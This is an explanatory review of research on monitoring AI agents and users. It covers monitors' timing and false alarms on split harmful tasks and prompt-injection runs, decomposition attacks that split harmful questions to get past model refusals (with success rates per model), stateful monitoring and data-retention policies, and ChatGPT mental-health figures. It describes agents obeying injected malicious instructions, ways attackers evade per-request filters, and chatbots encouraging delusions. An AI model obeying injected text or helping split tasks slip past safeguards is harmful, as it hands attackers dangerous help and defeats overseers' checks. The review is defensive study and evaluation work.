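| Harmless tasks in several steps | 583 | Completes the task |
| Split tasks mixed with harmless requests | 582 | Completes the harmful task |
| Split tasks with a refusal | 1,644 | Refuses at one of three points |
| Injected instructions, obeyed | 1,881 | Carries out the malicious instruction |
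| Injected instructions, refused | 947 | Does only what the user asked |

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Three use guard models like those that score single messages, and the other 14 give a general-purpose language model different instructions. In the main tests, that model was Google's Gemma 4. It scores messages for suspicion from 1 to 10, and the monitor flags the run as soon as a score reaches a chosen threshold. Four of the configurations show most of what the study found:

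- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The content monitor reads the conversation so far and rates the overall intention of the tasks.
- The action monitor reads the same conversation but rates only what the agent is doing now.
- The quote monitor has one call to the model pick out telling quotes from the conversation, and another call score them without the rest of the text.

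The study reports three measures. One is AUC (area under the curve), which the researchers calculate from the highest score in each run. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor would give 1. AUC needs no threshold, and it doesn't depend on when in the run the highest score occurred.

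Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to how a provider would use a monitor. The researchers allow only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs, and report the share of harmful runs flagged. Unlike F1, neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on the base rate. The timed measure keeps the 10% limit but counts a harmful run as caught only if the first flag falls inside the window.

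| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Flagged at any point | Flagged in window | Injection: AUC | Flagged at any point | Flagged in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Content | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | – | – |
| Action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quote | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The dashes mean that no threshold met the 10% limit. Even at its strictest setting, the content monitor flagged 63% of the harmless injection runs.

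On split tasks, the content monitor has the best AUC and recall but the worst timing of the four monitors. The quote monitor has the best timing, but it places its first flag inside the window in only about half of harmful runs. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Mixing harmless requests into the split tasks made little difference to any of these results.

The timing figures are somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure on the same runs they used to report it. When they set thresholds on separate harmless runs, the timed scores on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. In one such test, the quote monitor scored 37.8% and the action monitor scored 21.4%, below the single-message monitor's 33.4%. The finding that timing is poor on split tasks is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the monitors.

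A 10% false positive rate is also high, because nearly every flag would be wrong on a service where harmful runs are rare. The researchers chose 10% because most of the monitors could meet it. With a 2% limit, the single-message, content and action monitors would have no usable threshold in five of their six results.

### What the agent read and what it did

The content monitor did little better than chance on injected instructions because every run in that part of the benchmark contains one, including the harmless runs. An agent might read an email with a hidden instruction to transfer money, ignore it, and summarise the inbox as the user asked. A monitor that rates the conversation finds the same malicious text whether or not the agent obeys.

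Asking the monitor about the agent's current action instead raised the AUC on injections from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered it on split tasks by less than 0.01. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the same change raised the injection score from 0.69 to 0.99. The action monitor still reads the user's requests and the tool results, but only to interpret what the agent is doing.

Whether it is a mistake to flag an instruction the agent ignored depends on what the monitor is for. *AgentWatcher* (2026) defines the detector's job as deciding whether the outside text an agent has read contains malicious instructions, so by that definition flagging the ignored email is correct. Pramod and colleagues would count the same flag as a false positive. A company that wants to block the sender should count failed attempts too, but to decide whether to halt its agent, it needs to know whether the agent obeyed.

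*The Agent Knew* (2026) also judges what the agent does, but its unit is the single tool call. Its detector uses the agent's internal activity and has to separate calls that follow an injected instruction from all others, including calls by agents that saw an instruction and ignored it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless calls, it caught 88% of the hijacked calls on one model and 89% on another. Wrongly flagging 10% of calls is much less tolerable than wrongly flagging 10% of runs, because false alarms add up over a run with many calls.

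### When the agent refuses

Refusals are a harder test of whether a monitor judges actions. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful runs up to a certain message and then had the agent decline to continue. In one version the agent refuses just before what would have been its first harmful act, so it does nothing harmful and any flag counts as a false positive.

The action-based monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs on most of the models tested, several times their intended limit of 10%. They flagged preparatory steps before the refusal, not the refusal itself. The content monitor, which judges what the tasks are for, usually scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because a refusal explaining that the requests look like fraud counts as further evidence of fraud.

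For a provider that wants to stop harmful acts, these flags waste reviewers' time, since the agent was about to stop anyway. They could still help a provider decide whether to warn or ban the user, who asked for help with a harmful task even if the agent did nothing harmful.

### Moving the edges of the window

Much of the poor timing on split tasks depends on where the window starts. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was slightly late, and one was a plain mistake. If drafting the email counted as the start of the harm, a flag at message 14 in the example would be on time.

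They also tried a grace period, which opens the window a few messages sooner. These are the shares of harmful split tasks with a first flag inside the widened window:

| Monitor | No grace | One message | Four messages | Sixteen messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 33.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 70.1% |
| Content | 16.6% | 38.7% | 43.8% | 76.0% |
| Action | 43.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 82.8% |
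| Quote | 49.5% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 85.7% |

Counting flags that miss the window by one message more than doubles the content monitor's score and leaves the other monitors' scores unchanged. The content monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request immediately before the agent's harmful reply. The window can open only on a message from the agent, so those flags come one message too early. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, the content monitor reached 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%. The counting rule therefore explains most of the gap between the two monitors on split tasks.

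An early flag on a harmful run would still prevent the harm if the provider acted on it. The argument against crediting a monitor for early flags is that some harmless runs look the same up to that point. A company's security team might draft a deceptive email to test its staff, and nothing in the draft would distinguish the test from an attack. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 512 pairs of runs to train their monitor, each pair identical until the decisive step, where a single detail differs, such as the recipient or a permission. Acting on any flag before that step would stop the harmless run as well as the harmful one.

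Other researchers set the window differently. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, open it at the first observable sign of risk and close it just before the step that leads to irreversible harm. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, open it at the first harmful step and close it three steps later, which they consider about the time an operator needs to react. Gu and colleagues redefine the attack success rate as the share of harmful runs in which the monitor does not intervene while it could still prevent the harm. Early flags count in the monitor's favour, and a separate measure on harmless runs penalises overcaution.

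The table below applies all four rules to the stolen-data example. It treats the draft at message 14 as the first sign of risk, message 25 as the first harmful step, and sending the first deceptive email, at message 32, as the irreversible act.

| First flag | Pramod and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Felicia and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | Early | Early | Early | In time |
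| Message 14 | Early | In time | Early | In time |
| Message 25 | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| Message 60 | In time | Late | Late | Late |
| Message 71 | Late | Late | Late | Late |

The four rules agree only on messages 25 and 71. At message 60, the Oxford rule is the most lenient because it counts only reaching the final goal, even though the agent has already done serious damage.

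Each rule still reveals failures that a single label would hide. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor that used 847 fixed rules. It flagged 86% of harmful runs, but only 23% of those flags fell inside the window, about what random timing would achieve, so it caught roughly 20% of harmful runs in time. A language model acting as the monitor flagged 95% of harmful runs, and 89% of its flags were in time. Sun and colleagues tested 16 models, the best of which stopped 40.74% of runs inside the window and named the right type of risk. On average, the 16 models stopped 47% of runs too early and fewer than 1% too late.

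Late flags are a bigger problem for some filters designed to judge text. Gu and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of harmful runs at some point, but only 24.4% of all harmful runs in time. The attack success rate against it is therefore 75.6% under their definition, which counts only flags raised in time, and would be 56.3% if late flags also counted.

### Written by one model, labelled by another

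Pramod and colleagues built the runs in the Oxford benchmark from requests and partial runs in existing datasets. Gemma 4 wrote the rest, including the results of tools that never ran. For split tasks, Gemma could see the harmful goal while writing and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked, which might have left clues that a monitor wouldn't find in real runs. When the researchers regenerated 50 harmful runs without showing Gemma the goal, the content monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. This makes it less likely that the monitor relied on those clues, but Gemma's writing may contain others.

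Claude Opus 5, a language model, also marked where the window opens in split tasks. It found no concretely harmful act in 105 of the 1,164 runs labelled harmful, so the researchers left those out of the timing results but kept them in the AUC. A model from another company labelled 40 of the runs and chose the same opening message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an act was harmful, not when it happened. A monitor's timing score on split tasks therefore partly measures how closely the monitor agrees with Claude about what counts as harm.

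The benchmark also assumes that each harmful task fits within one run. If a user spreads the steps over several chats, the window may start in one record and end in another, and only a monitor that follows the user across requests could find both ends.

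## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

A pupil has to write a history essay without help. On Monday the pupil asks a librarian for an opening sentence about the French Revolution, on Tuesday for three causes of the bread shortages, and on later days for an objection and a conclusion. By Friday the librarian has more or less written the essay. None of the answers was improper, and honest pupils ask the same questions every week. The librarian could have noticed the problem only by remembering that the same pupil had asked all of them.

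People can divide some harmful tasks into requests that are each acceptable, so that only the combined answers do harm. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who used chatbots to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, just as honest applicants do.

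In such cases, a filter that judges each request separately cannot make the right decision for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same question in a month, and one of them needs the answer for a harmful task. The filter must either wrongly refuse the other 999 or help that one person. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because all 1,000 requests could be worded identically.

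The alternative is to read requests together, including those from separate chats. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier requests.

### Questions that a weak model can't answer

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much splitting a harmful task helps an attacker and how easily a monitor can detect it. Existing test questions suited neither purpose. Many were so easy that a weak model without safeguards could answer them, so a stronger model added little. Others weren't harmful enough to trigger refusals. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

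The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and kept only those that passed three filters. They call the method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Several strong models that are willing to answer agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Weak models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

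The final 50 are biology questions, and the researchers also kept some on cybersecurity.

Relying on agreement among strong models instead of a checked answer key is a weakness. If the agreed answer were wrong for 1% of the 1,227 questions, about 12 questions would be affected. Most of them would probably pass the last filter, because a weak model that chose the right answer would be marked wrong. They could make up nearly a quarter of the final 50. There is some evidence that the problem is not this large. Across ten models, scores on the final questions closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94), while scores on WMDP's own biology questions hardly did (0.11).

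### How much a split task helps

Brown and colleagues measure "misuse uplift", which is the share of questions an attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help minus the share a weak model answers correctly alone. If the attacker reaches 60% and the weak model 25%, the uplift is 35 percentage points. An ordinary attack success rate leaves out the subtraction, so it would count a jailbreak as a success even if the attacker could have got the same answer from a weak model.

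The baseline is low partly because the researchers used the same weak model to help select the questions, keeping those it tended to get wrong. A different weak model might do better on them, which would reduce the uplift.

Every attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question, so splitting tasks didn't allow more tries. The table shows the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The third column gives the score of the most successful of four other jailbreak methods on each model.

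| Model | Direct request | Best other jailbreak | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Compared with the best other jailbreak, splitting tasks helped most on GPT-5, which refused almost every direct request and resisted the other jailbreaks well. It made little difference on o3-mini, which usually answered anyway. GPT-5 was safer than o3-mini by 76 percentage points on direct requests, but by only 31 points on split tasks. A developer who tested only direct requests would therefore overestimate how much safer GPT-5 was on split tasks.

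GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the partial requests, so a provider that counted blocked requests might have thought the safeguards were working fairly well.

The gain seems to come from avoiding refusals, not just from calling the model more often. When the researchers split harmless questions that the model would have answered directly, accuracy fell.

With four options per question, someone who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50% on average, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the attacker learned half of the answers. The models are also old by now, which makes the table more useful for judging the choice of test than the safety of current systems.

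### Judging requests or judging users

To test detection, Brown and colleagues gave monitors partial requests. They counted requests from ordinary WMDP questions as harmless and those from the refused questions as harmful. The label therefore depends on a request's source and may not be visible in its text, so even an excellent monitor might be unable to separate them all.

The results are AUC scores, as in the tests of agent monitors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the last column, the monitor ranks users instead of requests.

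| Monitor | Single jailbreak prompts | Single partial requests | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | – | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Llama Guard was only slightly better than chance on the partial requests. Training improved it, but it still ranked partial requests less accurately than it ranked jailbreak prompts.

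The user-level monitor first uses a classifier to score each request separately, then keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests from the user's whole history. A language model reads these requests together and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the system refuses that user's further requests. The monitor therefore judges, blocks and counts users rather than individual requests.

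Changing the unit of analysis from requests to users helped the larger model much more than it helped Llama Guard (0.15 against 0.03). This makes sense if the second stage depends on detecting how requests fit together, which a small model trained to label single texts may do poorly.

The researchers also tried a simpler memory that held only the most recent requests, fewer than 100. It worked when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but failed when most were harmless, because the revealing ones had dropped out of memory. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better, but a high proportion of harmless requests still caused many more false alarms with every classifier they tried.

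An AUC of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are harmful, and accepts wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21 of the 100 harmful users and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 480 would be correct. A monitor with an AUC of 0.79 would catch about 12. Either monitor could help choose which users a person or another system should examine more closely.

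The researchers built each artificial user in this test by drawing 10 to 400 requests from their test material, so even the harmless users asked about sensitive biology. Ordinary users, who ask about recipes and spreadsheets, should be easier to identify as harmless. As with agent runs, the AUC does not measure how early attackers are flagged, although the researchers define success as flagging them before they finish.

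### Linked requests and shared answers

These user-level results all assume that the provider can trace a person's requests to one stable account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study what happens when it can't. They point out that earlier stateful monitors worked well when they could read the whole history over which the answers were spread.

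Sun and colleagues distinguish between requests that a service can link and requests whose answers reach the same person. A service can link requests by account, timing or other technical data. But a split task succeeds when one person or team receives all the answers, which the service can't observe directly.

The librarian would have the same difficulty with notes organised by library card. If the pupil used a brother's card for half of the questions, the notes would show two unfinished enquiries, and neither would look like an essay. If a whole family shared one card, the notes might list a nurse's question about sleeping pills, a gardener's about weedkiller and a teenager's about chemistry homework, which could look alarming together even though nobody had combined the answers. Similarly, judging harm by account can miss a harmful task split across several accounts, and can block innocent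 people who share one.

Reading the requests more carefully may not correct either error, because the same requests, from the same accounts and in the same order, could come from one person who combines the answers or from several strangers. Sun and colleagues conclude that judging by account protects only to the extent that accounts can be reliably matched to people.

### Safety identifiers

It is especially hard to identify individual users when people use a model through another company's product. A homework app might send the questions of 20,000 pupils to OpenAI under the developer's single account. A monitor that judged by account would treat all the pupils as one user.

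OpenAI therefore asks developers to label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing the username or email address, so that OpenAI can link a user's requests without receiving either. Developers don't have to use these identifiers.

Identifiers make the most difference when OpenAI takes action. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a whole organisation after suspicious activity if the developer has not supplied identifiers. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, so in the homework app one pupil would lose access instead of 20,000.

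A user's identifier can also affect how OpenAI handles later requests. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may delay the start of a reply while it runs further checks. If it considers a violation clear, it blocks the identifier, and it can't currently unblock individual identifiers. A developer could presumably restore an innocent user's access by issuing a new identifier. But a guilty user could return in the same way, and OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

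The identifier is only as reliable as the developer's sign-up process. Someone who registers with two email addresses would normally get two identifiers. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session ID, which may change on the next visit. OpenAI also says that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further. That would make split tasks easier to detect, but a pupil who only wants help with fractions would have to provide one too.

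### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Stateful monitoring also needs a record of what users asked, but many businesses had arranged for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them.

How much a provider needs to store depends on the monitor. If 1,000 employees each send 50 requests a day, a 30-day record holds 1.5 million requests. A monitor that kept only each employee's 30 most suspicious requests, as in Brown and colleagues' study, would hold at most 30,000, or 2% of that. But those requests, such as a lawyer's questions about a client's fraud case, would be the most likely to embarrass someone, and the monitor might keep them for years.

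Anthropic keeps the full text of prompts and replies for the models listed in its *Covered Models*. The list started with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and now includes the 5.2 versions. By default, Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days and then deletes it, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the text. Automated systems review what is stored.

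Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is insufficient, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Some cases also involved login details stolen from business customers. A thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, but a change from the account's normal behavior reveals the theft.

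Anthropic expected to lose business by requiring data logs. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that competitors might not follow, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

Customers in regulated industries objected. According to Anthropic, many must follow strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own staff to do any human review. Storing data with another company would also require them to notify their customers and update contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that European privacy law makes storage by the provider awkward to approve.

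### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system it presented as a way to keep zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about the problem. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction alone, while harmful intentions often become clear only across several. Axios reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could come from a security team, but together they might point to an attack.

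With Private Safety Processing, the customer's prompts and replies stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems compare related interactions there and raise an alert if they find a worrying pattern. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI's staff can't open the content, but the customer can share it, for instance in an appeal.

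OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* on 2 September that the company was backing away from the requirement after businesses complained. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts directly to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read anything.

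The new system is arriving in phases. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. Real-time filters still apply, but monitoring that depends on stored conversations presumably can't. For these customers, Anthropic has accepted, at least temporarily, the gap that the rule was meant to close.

The two companies' defaults now look similar. OpenAI keeps logs from its developer service for up to 30 days unless it has approved a customer for an exception. It may withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It can then store their content in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. Alternatively, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep flagged content that its staff may read. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse,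 even for customers with zero retention.

On its cybersecurity models, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from zero-retention customers, whose content it does not keep, in addition to the limits on users and organisations that apply to everyone.

### Objections to monitoring without reading

Outsiders can't easily check whether such a system works as promised. The Next Web made this objection in August, when OpenAI had published no technical details. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix to that paper. But a paper can only describe the design, and customers also need to know that the software in use matches the description.

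In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, points to remote attestation as part of the answer. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it is running. Tetali also lists problems that remain difficult, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because the proof applies to only one version of the software, so someone has to check each new version.

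Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he argues that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information, and that zero retention has moved the work of investigating to the customer. A bank with a security department can probably do that work, but a firm of ten people may have nobody who can tell whether an alert is right.

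False alarms make this more serious. Anthropic's staff could check reports on computer use against the original exchanges, but an OpenAI employee who receives only "cybersecurity, high severity" can't. If harmful users are rare, most alerts will be wrong, as in the example with a million users. The company will then depend on innocent customers to come forward with their own records.

Sending alerts to the customer also assumes that the customer is honest. This works well if an employee misuses the model or a thief steals a password, because the company wants to know. If the company is a front for fraud, the alert goes to the fraudsters, though OpenAI would still see the category and severity and could close the account. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to compare requests sent through different customers, which is the gap between linked requests and shared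 answers that Sun and colleagues describe.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Customers can't tell from the announcements how many attacks the monitoring would catch that a filter on single requests would miss, or how many innocent users it would flag. Anthropic mentions substantial evidence of attempted misuse but doesn't say how much of it was found because the company had kept 30 days of records.

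The dispute is also limited to business customers and developers. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT plans, and that the data settings for those plans remain unchanged. Zero retention never applied to those plans, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI from comparing a consumer's conversations over time.

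## ChatGPT's mental health figures: users and messages

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate both as a share of the users active in a given week and as a share of all messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
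|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the users, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies. A person who mentions suicidal plans is counted the same way whether ChatGPT gives good advice or a dangerous answer. Many of these people would have been in distress even if they had never opened ChatGPT.

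### Extremely rare, or over a million people

OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* based its headline on the same estimates. OpenAI's post gave no user total, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) also calculated the figure for psychosis or mania, about 560,000.

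Both descriptions are accurate. The share is more useful for comparing ChatGPT with another chatbot, or this year's users with last year's. The head count is more useful to a crisis line deciding how many people to hire, but it can rise as ChatGPT gains users even if nobody's risk has changed. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children. At the 2025 share, more than 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. That is only a projection, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

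OpenAI notes that the categories overlap but doesn't state by how much, so adding them together risks counting people twice. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Each of those groups had about 1.2 million members, so the combined total could be anywhere from about 1.2 million, if they were the same people, to 2.4 million, if nobody belonged to both.

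The unit also includes a time period, in this case a week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, they would make up 0.15% of a stable user base over a year. If they were different people each week, the yearly share would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The true share is between the two, and it affects what help would be useful. A small group in lasting trouble needs long-term care, while a large group with brief crises mostly needs to reach someone who can help that night.

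### Converting between users and messages

For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The two rates are linked by the number of messages that people send:

Flagged messages per affected user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × average messages per user

To see why, suppose a service has U users who send an average of m messages each per week. It has 0.01% × U × m flagged messages and 0.07% × U affected users. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of m ÷ 7 flagged messages per affected user, which is one seventh of an average user's weekly total. For emotional reliance, the fraction is one fifth.

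Turning this into a count requires a value for m, which OpenAI's post doesn't include. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, the average user flagged for psychosis or mania would send four flagged messages a week. If the average user sent 70, the number of flagged messages would be ten.

Even the one seventh is rough, because OpenAI rounded both shares to two decimal places. A reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the fraction could be between one fifteenth and almost a quarter. At 28 messages a week, that is from about two flagged messages to more than six.

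An average of four flagged messages per person could also come from a group in which one person, weeks into a delusion, sends 31 and nine others send one each. The fraction doesn't show how much of an affected person's own use is worrying either, because people in distress may write far more than the average user.

The same division doesn't work for suicide. OpenAI counted users only for explicit signs of possible planning or intent, but it counted messages for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is a much wider category. A message hinting that the writer's family would be happier without them could count towards the 0.05% of messages without its writer counting towards the 0.15% of users. Dividing the message figure by the user figure gives a third, but this would overstate how many explicit messages each affected user sends.

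The two rates can also change by different amounts over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. If average use doubled from 28 to 56 messages a week and affected users still sent four flagged messages each, the message rate for psychosis or mania would halve, from 0.01% to 0.005%, while the user rate would stay at 0.07%. A company that published only the message rate would appear to have halved the problem, when users had only sent more unflagged messages.

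### How well ChatGPT replied

OpenAI published the figures along with an update to its GPT-5 model. It estimates that, in real traffic, replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and in difficult ones about other mental health problems, and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

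OpenAI does give absolute scores for a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, on which the share of replies that met its guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure that appears to come from this score. But OpenAI picked the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The data don't support multiplying 1.2 million people by 9% to get 108,000 failures a week.

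Another OpenAI test used long conversations, also chosen for their difficulty, in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability but doesn't define reliability. As in jailbreak tests over several turns, the figure's meaning depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. A 95% rate is fairly good if it means that 95% of conversations contained no bad reply. But if it means that 95% of replies were acceptable, and failures were independent, only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of bad ones (0.95^20).

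Less than three weeks later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a review of four chatbots conducted with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, found that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, as quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's more favorable one. OpenAI's long conversations tested how the chatbot handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, and the reviewers acknowledged that chatbots had become better at this. Their review also covered conditions such as anxiety and depression, where the warning signs may be scattered over many messages.

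Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. When clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether it was desirable. Two people who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians shared a standard, but they still disagreed about roughly one reply in four. A score of 91% therefore measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's written guidelines, and an individual psychiatrist might reject some of the replies that passed. The 71–77% also applies only to judgments about replies, not to how reliably anyone could decide from a chat that the user was psychotic or suicidal.

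### Harm that builds up in one person

Emotional reliance is harder to judge from a single message than suicidal intent. OpenAI's definition refers to patterns of use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In one of its examples, a user tells ChatGPT they like talking to AI more than to real people. One person might write that after a dull party, and another after three months of ignoring their friends' calls. A classifier given only this message would have to label both people the same way.

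Reliance can also leave no trace in any message. A man who discusses football statistics with ChatGPT for four hours every night and has stopped seeing his friends may never mention either fact. OpenAI would have to examine his account over weeks to notice the long hours, and the account still wouldn't show that he had stopped seeing his friends.

Delusions can build up similarly. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how they can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. One warm reply about a destined soulmate could seem like harmless romance, but fifty of them might lead a lonely user to believe that the soulmate is coming.

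Time spent is an obvious alternative measure, but it also needs a suitable unit. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average could be 15 minutes even if 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, provided the rest spent just under 12 minutes. The second figure singles out heavy users, but it would miss a teenager who used ChatGPT in six separate half-hour sessions every day.

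ChatGPT's break reminders have the same weakness. In Common Sense Media's tests of the teen version, the reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single chat. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore talk all evening without a reminder.

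OpenAI's evidence that the reminders work is also incomplete. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that the user paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations with a reminder. Some of those users would have stopped that soon anyway. The figure covers only chats in which a reminder appeared, and estimating how many would have stopped requires a comparison with similar chats without reminders.

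### Alerts to parents

A suicidal teenager may need help after a single message. OpenAI lets parents link their account to their child's and promises to notify them in certain high-risk situations. Common Sense Media tested these alerts as part of a study of more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and half after.

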